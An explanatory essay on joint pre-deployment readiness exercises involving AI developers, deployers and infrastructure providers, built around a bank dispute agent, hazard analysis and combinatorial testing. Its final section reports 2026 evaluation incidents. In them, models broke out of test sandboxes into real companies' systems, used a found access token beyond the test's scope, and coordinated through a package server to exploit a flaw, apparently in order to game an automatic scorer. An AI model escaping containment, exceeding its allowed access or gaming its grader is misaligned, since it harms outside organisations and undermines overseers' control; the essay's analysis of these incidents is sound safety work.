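# Joint readiness exercises for AI systems before deployment

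## What is a joint readiness exercise, and how does it differ from ordinary testing?

A joint readiness exercise is a planned test that the organisations behind an AI system's different parts carry out together before the system goes into service. The developer trains the AI model and decides on its release. The deployer uses the system in its own service or operations. The infrastructure provider supplies the cloud, network, payment or power service that the system runs on or acts upon. Each brings its own software, staff or private information, and together they put the whole arrangement under strain with problems such as a surge of traffic, a failed server or a customer who lies. The practice comes from emergency management and computer security, where agencies and companies rehearse their responses to floods, power cuts and intrusions before a real one happens.

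For AI, the full version is so far mostly a proposal. No published exercise appears to have brought all three kinds of party together to work with a live frontier system before its release. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. There are also public red-teaming events, discussion exercises about AI incidents, and the older exercises of the finance and power sectors. A half-day discussion at the Pentagon in April 2026 perhaps came closest to bringing all the parties together (Jamison, 2026, *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders*). OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft met with US Army leaders, but they discussed an imagined future crisis, not a particular system awaiting release.

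### A bank, a developer and a cloud provider

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle payment disputes. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts through software tools. The bank's agent looks up transactions, questions the customer and files the claim. A developer built it, and a cloud provider hosts it. The card network that carries the claim is also an infrastructure provider, with its own rules and deadlines.

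The example is realistic. In its review of the year, *2025* (2025), the payments trade publication PYMNTS lists dispute triage among the jobs that companies are giving to agents. Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. The parties already have trouble working together. Six banks complained in September 2026 that dispute processes leave out some of the relevant parties and that liability is unclear, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). They were writing about agents that shop for customers, but a bank whose own agent handles the dispute faces many of the same problems.

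A joint readiness exercise tests the model together with its serving software, tools, permissions, safeguards and the people who operate it. This is broader than the definition of a system in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which defines a model as an architecture, its learned parameters and the code needed to run it, and treats it as a system only once it has further components such as a user interface. For the bank, the exercise covers the clerk who reviews the cases the agent passes up, the largest refund the agent may issue unaided, and the procedure for restarting the agent after a crash.

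The same model can become a different system when only its permissions change. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of customer-service tasks from regulated industries, has a test environment with two modes. In one, the agent drafts a dispute and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms the details. In the other, the agent submits the dispute itself. A bank that buys the model has to choose between such arrangements, and the developer's tests may have covered only one.

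### What each party tests alone

In single-party testing, one organisation plans and runs the tests using only the information and systems it controls. Such testing can be very good, and most knowledge about AI systems comes from it.

The developer runs capability evaluations, which measure how well the model does set tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Some of the newer benchmarks come close to the bank's actual work. Yu and colleagues open with a payment dispute. Two agents file identical claims, but one of them leaves out a notice that US rules require when the bank wants the customer to confirm the error in writing. A check of the final record would pass both. Across seven models and 120 tasks, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome and only 13.8% also followed the required process. (A failure here means a breach of the benchmark's own encoding of the rules,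 partly as judged by another language model, and is not a legal finding.)

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, the agents charged the customer the same processing fees twice. The paper is a single-author preprint, and outsiders cannot easily check its results because the tasks are private to keep them out of training data. Still, the errors are concrete and would matter to a bank. *FraudBench* (2026) adds a hostile caller, so the right response may be to refuse or to pass the case to a human.

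Neither CXBench nor Bank-World involves a real bank. In both, a language model plays the person the agent talks to, the records and tools are simulated, and no fraud team works alongside the agent.

The deployer then runs acceptance tests, which check the system against the deployer's own requirements, and staging tests, which run it in a copy of the real working environment. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give a checklist for this stage: set acceptance criteria, run complete workflows in staging, decide which actions need human review, and prepare a way to roll the agent back. They explain that this is hard because the same agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so criteria have to cover the spread of outcomes over many runs. An early mistake may also surface only dozens of steps later. Agent developers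 seem to neglect the conditions that an exercise would impose. In open-source agent projects, they report, only 7–8% of tests address security, performance, resilience and the like, and most of those concern security. Testing what an agent does when a tool times out or a service disappears requires causing the fault on purpose, which current agent software rarely makes possible.

The infrastructure provider knows a lot about causing faults on purpose. It runs load tests, which send more traffic than the service expects, and failover tests, which disable a component to see whether the backup takes over. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cutting the power to a system as a standard example of a test. The provider passes if service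 returns within the allotted time. It would not normally check whether an agent that was halfway through a claim will now file it again. That kind of mistake is a boundary failure, which arises from how different parties' components fit together, even though each component passes its own tests.

### Readiness, and what model tests leave out

"Readiness" usually has a loose meaning. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* uses it for how prepared a country or organisation is to adopt AI, judged by things like data quality and workforce skills. That is too general to test. A bank can be ready for AI in this sense and still have nobody on duty who knows how to stop a particular agent.

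*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) ties readiness to one institution, one system and one scale of use. A joint exercise needs to be just as specific, but it must cover all the parties. Readiness then means that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure provider can together run a particular system at a stated scale within stated limits, and can contain the harm when part of it fails.

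The evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs to help with screening. The team had data and an early model within two months, then spent more than six months getting approval and access at additional schools. The other analysed children's reading aloud for signs of learning risk. Before wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a formal route for referring children to qualified staff, rules on consent and data retention, and a plan for changes of leadership. Both projects stalled before broad rollout, and model quality was not the main obstacle in either.

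Legara and colleagues sort such obstacles into five groups: approvals and daily workflow, access to data, human oversight, funding after the pilot, and legal basis. Oversight affects the bank most directly. Plenty of guidance calls for a human in the loop, but the usual evaluation tools do not establish whether qualified reviewers exist or have the authority to overrule the system. If the dispute agent handles ten thousand cases a day and passes one in twenty to a person, the bank needs enough staff to review five hundred cases a day, and benchmark scores do not show whether it has them.

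Two projects from one school system are weak evidence for a general framework, especially one developed from those same projects, and the authors say that independent teams would have to replicate it elsewhere. The narrower claim that a model can pass its tests while the institution around it is unable to use it seems safe. But their method is a structured review, in which a team answers questions about the institution. Such a review can establish that a referral route exists on paper, while a joint readiness exercise tests whether the route works by sending five hundred cases through it.

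### Stress tests and the formats of exercises

A stress test deliberately puts the system under test in conditions worse than ordinary service, to find where and how it fails. Much AI research uses the phrase more narrowly, for attacks on a model's safeguards. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public red-teaming exercise of 2024 in which volunteers tried to "stress test" the guardrails of three language models, getting as many rule-breaking outputs from them as they could. There the strain falls on the model alone. In the bank's case it can also fall on the dispute staff, the cloud service and the telephone line between them. (Bank supervisors use the same phrase for a calculation of whether a bank's capital would survive a recession, which is a different matter altogether.)

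In their guide, Grance and colleagues use "test" for systems and components, and "exercise" for a simulated emergency that tries out a plan and the people who must carry it out. Radack (2006), in *Maintaining Effective Information Technology (IT) Security Through Test, Training, and Exercise Programs*, a NIST bulletin about the guide, also separates both from security certification, which concerns systems under normal conditions. An AI agent does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is software to be tested but also does a clerk's work under a plan shared with human clerks, so it belongs in the exercise as well. The guide is also limited to single organisations and expressly leaves out large events involving several.

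Exercise formats differ mainly in how much of the scenario is actually carried out. In one scenario, the cloud provider loses a data centre while the agent has several thousand disputes open.

In a tabletop exercise, the participants talk through their response to a written scenario, and no live system runs. A facilitator describes the outage, then introduces an inject, which is a new piece of information or event. For example, the facilitator might say that the agent has restarted and customers are reporting duplicate claims, then ask who decides to switch it off. The participants risk losing an afternoon and perhaps some embarrassment in front of a supplier. The larger danger is that everyone believes untested answers, such as a manager's claim that her team can stop the agent in five minutes.

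In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. The bank's dispute team works through a backlog by hand in a copy of the case system, and the cloud provider's incident desk takes actual calls. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), notes that the movement of people and equipment is usually still simulated. These exercises take up staff hours and can cause confusion, since someone outside the exercise may mistake a practice alarm for a real one.

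In a live exercise, staff take real actions on production or staging systems. The cloud provider disables the component, the agent restarts, and someone at the bank has to find the off switch. FEMA calls the largest of these events full-scale exercises, in which several agencies act as if the incident were real. On a staging system with invented customers, the parties risk losing engineering time and exposing confidential details to one another. On the production system they also risk customers' money, so there is good reason to start with staging. Preparation grows with the risk. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* ranks seminars lowest and full-scale exercises highest in the commitment they require.

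### Testing behaviour and testing response

An exercise can test both how the AI system behaves and how the organisations respond when it misbehaves. In Rupawalla's simulated bank, for example, an agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650, even though it had seen that a revised approval request was still pending. The benchmark scored this behaviour zero. A test of the response would examine whether anyone at the bank notices the payment that day, whether the bank can recall it, who tells the developer, and whether the developer warns the other banks that use the same model.

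Existing exercises with several organisations tend to focus on incident response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two tabletops on AI incidents, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives on information sharing, response procedures and incident plans. The first tabletop lasted four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, and would be a poor way to measure a model's error rate. The tabletops that G7 finance ministers agreed to hold in October 2026 have even less to do with testing a model. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that the authorities will rehearse their response to attackers who use AI.

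Much of the argument over whether exercises are worth the trouble comes from confusing them with tests. Sceptics who complain that a tabletop exercise cannot find a flaw in a model are right, because no model runs in one, but they are judging the exercise as if it were a test. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they offer a smooth tabletop exercise as evidence that a system is safe to release.

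Ordinary tests and joint exercises also need different amounts of repetition. On Rupawalla's single-turn tasks, where the agent receives one assignment and no further messages from the user, Gemini earned full marks in 38.5% of attempts, but it did not do so all eight times on any of the 25 tasks. In a day's exercise, the agent may handle a given situation only once. If a fault appears in one run out of eight, a single run will miss it seven times out of eight, and it takes 23 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Developers and deployers can easily do those runs by themselves overnight. Faults in the response are often more consistent. If the bank's night desk has no number for the developer's engineer on call, the number will be missing every time, so one rehearsal is enough to find the problem.

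A live joint exercise can test the agent's behaviour and the bank's response at once, but this makes the result harder to interpret. If the agent happens to behave well that day, nobody learns whether the bank would have caught it behaving badly. Organisers can script misbehaviour so that the bank has something to respond to, but then the exercise only covers failures that somebody has already thought of.

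## Which failures can every party miss when it tests alone?

Testing parts separately works well for some properties. Engineers can find the weight of an aircraft, for example, by adding up the weights of its pieces. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in complex systems, says this approach is valid only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops among the parts, and engineers must be able to examine their interactions two at a time. Weight meets these conditions, but safety often does not, because two parts can each do what their designers wanted and still cause harm together.

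*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a small version of this claim. The proof starts from a list of what each agent can do, plus rules under which anyone who can do both A and B can also do C. Suppose one of a bank's agents can read account records and another can send email outside the bank. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can do it together if they can pass text to each other. Approving each agent separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a similar result with different mathematics, and adds that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

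These proofs establish less about practice than their titles suggest. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. The proof also doesn't show how common such combinations are. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that required several conditions to be met at once. But such a step can be harmless (a flight booking may need both a price and a visa check), so the figure is not a failure rate.

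*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes the argument much further and dismisses claims about a component's safety made without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". That seems too strong, because a developer who discovers that an agent charges fees twice has found a real fault, whichever bank uses the agent. The failures that matter for joint exercises are those left once every party has done its own testing well.

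### Five kinds of boundary failure

Sometimes two parties rely on assumptions that contradict each other. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the ferries arrived full of cars that nobody could drive, and service stopped until enough tow trucks came. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a similar conflict inside an AI agent that manages a user's calendar. One tool gives the agent the full details of every event, which is fine as long as only the user sees them. Another tool emails whatever the agent writes to any address. When a medical appointment overlaps with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues,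 even though both tools work correctly.

A safeguard can also be missing because each party thinks another one runs it. Suppose the bank sends its dispute agent whole letters from customers, some of which contain card numbers. The bank's staff assume that the developer's service deletes the numbers before storing anything, while the developer's staff assume that the bank removes them before sending the letters. Each party can test everything it thinks it is responsible for and find nothing wrong.

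Other failures depend on a combination of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives the example of a router that fails only when it uses one protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. For the dispute agent, the developer might place the bank's rules at the start of the text that the model reads, the bank might attach the full correspondence for every case, and the cloud provider might cut the earliest text when a request gets too long. Any two of these choices may be harmless together, but with all three, the refund limit is cut from a long case and the agent doesn't see it.

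Parties that test alone can also miss failures in shared dependencies, which affect everyone at once. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warns that a compromised AI supplier can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. An ordinary outage can also affect them all. For example, ten banks might use the same developer's agent, each with a fallback in which staff telephone the card network. Each bank might have tested its fallback on a quiet morning, but if the developer's service went down, all ten would call the same number and could overwhelm it. A backup can also depend on the thing it is meant to back up. Leveson and Thomas describe battery malfunctions on an airliner in 2013, in which the system for removing smoke lost power because of the same malfunction that produced the smoke.

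Finally, a warning may reach nobody able to act on it. The cloud provider's monitoring system detects thousands of identical requests from the agent and automatically messages the account contact, who works in the bank's billing office. She has no authority to stop the agent and may not know what it does. The dispute manager could stop it in a minute but is not on the mailing list. When each party tests alone, the provider's alarm test passes because the message is sent, and the bank's shutdown test passes because the manager already knows when to press the button.

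### How STPA looks for these failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures on paper. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, car-making and defence. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines have to keep a process within safe limits and can fail to do so even when nothing breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of training slides, lists causes that the method looks for, including flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems.

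The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. For the bank's dispute agent, one loss is that the bank or a shop pays the same refund twice, and another is that a customer does not get a refund she is owed. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One hazard is that the agent has filed two claims for one transaction. The safety constraint forbids this hazard, so the agent must never file two claims for one transaction.

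Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The bank's dispute manager sets the refund limit and can suspend the agent. The developer updates the model. The agent sends claims to the card network, which returns a confirmation. The cloud provider starts and restarts the agent, and may or may not notify the bank. Even drawing the diagram can be useful, since an arrow for an order with no arrow for feedback suggests that someone lacks information they need.

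In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are the ways each order in the diagram could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives the four standard possibilities: nobody gives the order, somebody gives it when it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or out of sequence, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The agent might never file a claim, file a duplicate, or file before the customer has confirmed the details. Duration hardly applies to a single filing, but it matters for the manager's order to suspend the agent, because the deadlines for open disputes pass if the suspension lasts too long.

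The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. In one scenario for the duplicate claim, the agent files a claim and the card network accepts it, but the cloud provider restarts the agent before the confirmation arrives. The agent finds no confirmation in its records, so it files again under a new reference number. Because the number is new, the network opens a second claim. The provider restored service within its allotted time, the agent did not abandon an open dispute, and the network processed two claims in the proper form. A possible remedy is to keep one reference number across all attempts, so that the network can reject the repeat.

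The bank could not have written this scenario from its own files. The developer knows how the agent numbers its claims, the provider knows when it restarts programs, and the card network knows how it recognises duplicates. Mylius recommends that anyone carrying out an STPA collect details from people who know the system's design and deployment well. When a system has several owners, those people work for different employers.

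Mylius applied STPA to an imagined case in which an AI company does its own research with an agent that it does not fully trust and that might leak confidential code. Starting from one of eighteen hazards, Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a reset function that nobody had checked properly, and others were organisational. For example, security staff might notice a leak but lack the authority to shut down the agent if research managers objected. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside existing safety frameworks and model evaluations. The scenarios could also be used in tabletop exercises.

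This is a demonstration rather than a trial. Nobody checked the scenarios against a working system, and the earlier safety argument used for comparison was only a sketch, which its writers did not intend to be exhaustive. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might find the same causes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA into a guideline for AI projects, similarly reports that the method can reveal possible sources of harm in development and in operation. A pilot at Google, which Mylius describes, is better evidence that the method finds faults people care about. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and identified defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the people who made that estimate had the benefit of hindsight and had just spent five months on the method. Google also presumably had most of the relevant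 facts in-house, unlike a bank.

### Counting the combinations

If the developer has 6 settings for the agent, the bank has 5 sets of approval rules, and the cloud provider has 4 policies for timeouts and restarts, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible combinations.

If each party varies only its own settings and leaves the rest at their defaults, the developer tries 6 combinations, the bank 5 and the provider 4, for a total of 15. All three try the combination in which everything is at its default, so only 13 of the 15 are different. The other 107 possible combinations remain untried.

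Most of those 107 may be harmless. The 13 runs can expose a fault that depends on a single setting, but they will miss one that needs non-default settings from two different parties, however carefully each party works. There are 30 + 24 + 20 = 74 pairs of settings from different parties, and the 13 runs cover 27 of them. In each of the remaining 47 pairs, neither setting is a default, so repeating the same runs would not test any of them.

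Covering every pair takes at least 30 runs, because there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of developer and bank settings and each run can include only one. Thirty runs are enough if the organisers rotate the provider's policies through them in the right order. The saving grows with the number of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a program that must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser and other components, and they cover every pair in 10 tests.

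An AI agent increases the number of tests because each combination needs repeating. A fault that appears one time in eight calls for 23 runs of each combination, so the 30 combinations require 690 runs. Software can handle that many without much trouble, but a human dispute team could hardly take part in them all.

Pairs would be enough if real faults never needed more than two conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied this by going through 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA and counting the conditions that triggered each failure. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software. The 2010 guide puts these figures together with later ones for network security:

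| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions, and most needed only one or two. Testing all pairs of conditions may still miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, according to the guide. It also seems to find a smaller share of the bugs where components connect. The 2004 paper cites tests of NASA's Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs exposed over 80% of certain planning errors, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

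The table does not measure boundary failures. A quarter of the NASA failures needed exactly two conditions, but one organisation may have controlled both and so could have found the failure by itself. The figures do not distinguish these cases from those where two organisations each controlled one condition. The data are also old, cover ordinary software, and include only failures that somebody noticed and wrote down (of 342 recalls of medical devices, only 109 had enough detail to count). Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that the method may work less well where the order of events matters. Order matters for the dispute agent because a restart just after filing produces a duplicate, while one just before filing is harmless.

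### Could one party simulate the others?

A sceptic could still argue that a joint exercise is unnecessary. If the bank had the list of settings and a copy of each component, it could run all 120 combinations alone over a weekend. The bank could get close to this in several ways. The other parties could supply staging copies of their systems. They could also sign interface contracts, which state exactly what each component accepts and what it must provide, in a form that software can check. Or the bank could build a digital twin, a simulation that it keeps up to date with data from the real system.

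This is a good objection, and some of the theory supports it. Spera proves that checking agents one by one is insufficient, but the same paper gives a fast procedure for working out everything a group of agents can do, given a complete list of their abilities and how these combine. So the parties need shared information, which a spreadsheet might provide. Doshi and colleagues offer a small working example of the contract approach. They propose labels that mark which data are private and which tools send data outside, and they wrote a formal model of the calendar agent with these labels. Their checking software quickly found ways for private data to leak into an email when there were no rules. Once the rules were added, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

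Companies also find failures between their own systems without outside help. *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?* (2024) describes how Netflix deliberately causes random faults in its live service to see what breaks. According to an analysis of cloud service failures cited in the same paper, nobody can understand these failures by studying one system in isolation. When one company owns all the systems, though, it can study them together itself.

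The objection holds when the bank can learn the relevant facts, knows which ones to ask for, and can afford to reproduce them. The bank can then run any test that a joint exercise would run, more often and for less money. A joint exercise adds value only when at least one of those conditions isn't met.

Parties keep some facts private. The card network will probably not share its fraud detection rules, because criminals could exploit them, and a developer may be just as guarded about how its safeguards work. Thapa and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure often depend on AI models that a vendor controls and that they cannot inspect. An exercise is not always needed to get around this secrecy, since a party may be willing to answer a narrow question in confidence. But sometimes the owner can let others test against the real system without revealing how it works. For example,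 the network could run the agent's practice claims through its actual fraud filter and report which ones it would have blocked.

Other facts take too much work to reproduce. The bank can write a program that simulates the card network's telephone desk, but it has to guess how long eight tired people take to answer calls from ten banks at three in the morning. It also has to guess how much spare capacity a cloud provider would have during a regional outage. The simulation is only as accurate as these guesses, and the easiest way to replace them with good numbers may be to bring in the real staff and systems for an afternoon.

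The hardest facts to uncover are those whose holder does not realise they matter. The rental company knew about its anti-theft device, and the ferry operator knew its passengers switched off their engines. Either company could easily have shared what it knew. But a contract between them would probably have covered only prices and parking, and a digital twin of the ferry would have modelled cars that start when the driver turns the key.

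Leveson and Thomas describe how a missing detail spoiled a simulation. A university's flight simulator used the same pedals as the certified aircraft, but in the simulator they kept breaking. An aircraft pitches slightly downwards as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software left this movement out. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they would have in the aircraft. It took real pilots to expose the omission. But the pedals never broke in the aircraft, so the example also shows that a careless joint exercise, even with real participants, can produce failures that would not occur in ordinary service.

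The five kinds of boundary failure therefore do not all justify the same effort. Two engineers with a list of safeguards can find out in an hour that nobody deletes the card numbers. Once someone suspects the duplicate claim, the bank can settle it by asking the developer and the card network and running a simple staging test. If nobody suspects it, the bank will not know to ask, and may first learn of it when the real provider restarts the real agent halfway through a claim. The overloaded telephone desk and the warning that goes to the wrong office are harder to settle by correspondence, because the people involved may believe that the procedure works.

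## What do recent incidents show about failures between organisations?

In July and August 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. They explained in unusual detail what each party had known beforehand, so we can ask whether a joint exercise would have exposed the problem. A fair assessment compares the joint exercise with the simplest check that one party could have made alone.

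These cases cover only part of the arrangement in the bank example, because the models were still under evaluation and had no deployer. The developer dealt instead with whoever ran the test and with companies that did not know a test was happening. Three failures in ordinary service, none involving an attack, are closer to the bank's situation.

### Tests at a shared evaluator

Developers often hire outside firms to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular does this for several developers. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block this work so they can measure everything the model can do. With those safeguards off, other people's systems are safe only if the test environment is properly sealed.

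Some of these environments had an open internet connection by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt given to its model, Claude, described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the flag. In the worst case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also mistaken a real website for the fictional target in a test at Irregular. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar break-in the next day.

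Anthropic wrote the prompt, and Irregular built the environment. Anyone who compared the prompt with the network settings would have seen that they contradicted each other. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding and says that neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally makes sure a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website. This name passed the check even though it belonged to a little-known site.

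A short program could have found the open connection with less effort than a joint exercise. It could have tried to load a public web page from the test machine and cancelled the test if the page appeared. Irregular could have run the program alone, and Anthropic could probably have run it through the same tools that Claude used. Anthropic lists checking the internet access paths among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

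Watching the models would have been much less effective. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, organisers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The logs were also hard to use because they were full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out.

Cooperation mattered more after the discovery. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The warning had to go through Irregular because each developer could search only its own records, while Irregular knew who else had used the same environment. Irregular now wants companies to agree in advance how they will share evidence such as transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. A tabletop exercise would be a sensible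 way to work out such an agreement. But it would have saved only a few days, and the earliest known incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, dates from January.

Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 runs, missed the January incident. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation it had asked to investigate. Preparing records for an outsider exposed a gap in the internal search, which is some evidence for involving other parties, although this benefit did not require an exercise.

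The companies still disagree about how widespread the fault was. Irregular says it originated in a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, all with the same unintended access. Repairing one scenario may be enough if Irregular is right, but if Anthropic is right, the fault was in how the two companies agreed on the set-up of their tests. Irregular's own remedies fit Anthropic's account better, since they include a clearer process for documenting and agreeing the set-up of each challenge.

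They also differ over responsibility. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) responded by asking about Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual activity, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These questions are reasonable, because lowering the safeguards made isolation essential and gave Meta good reason to check the isolation itself. The consequences were also serious. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reports that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a better way to find faults, however the contracts divide responsibility.

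Isolation would have contained the models without improving their behaviour. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, had considerable evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model stopped only if that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic ran these experiments alone, so this part of the problem didn't require a joint exercise either. It required a test with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution, which nobody at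 Anthropic had thought of before the incidents.

### A test with internet access switched on deliberately

In a July test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Trying to load a web page would therefore not have revealed a problem. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. The instructions did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

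AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In one of those two events, the other developer's agent had left an access token for an outside service in public view, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it. Neither developer would have seen this by testing only its own model.

Part of the response was very good. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. But AISI didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later.

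AISI and the developers could probably have found the missing rule by spending an hour before the test discussing examples, such as whether an agent was allowed to open an account with an outside company or use a login it found. AISI could have asked these questions alone, but the developers knew more about what their latest models were likely to try. A tabletop exercise could also have settled when AISI would call the developers. Neither the discussion nor the exercise would have shown whether the models would obey the rule. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, stopping conditions and notification.

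### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI said in its August statement that the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was separate from the incident involving its models during Irregular's tests. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as the result of an internal evaluation in its own research environment. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI is also among the developers whose models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) correctly reports.

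OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but let them install software through an internal package server running Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, reached the internet, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on the server. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

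The simple check that would have caught Irregular's mistake would have missed this problem, because the agents had no direct internet connection. They got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for a legitimate purpose. As METR understands it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to stop different users from communicating through it, yet OpenAI was relying on an environment in which hundreds of supposedly separate agents shared it. An engineer from JFrog could probably have pointed out that mismatch in a short conversation. The unknown flaw was harder to catch, because JFrog could not have warned OpenAI about something it hadn't found. Somebody would have had to attack the server deliberately to find it, and OpenAI could do that by itself.

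The benchmark's creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A model trained to be extremely persistent was therefore spending long periods on problems that may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI could have looked for such tasks in its own results and removed them, or limited how long the agents worked on them.

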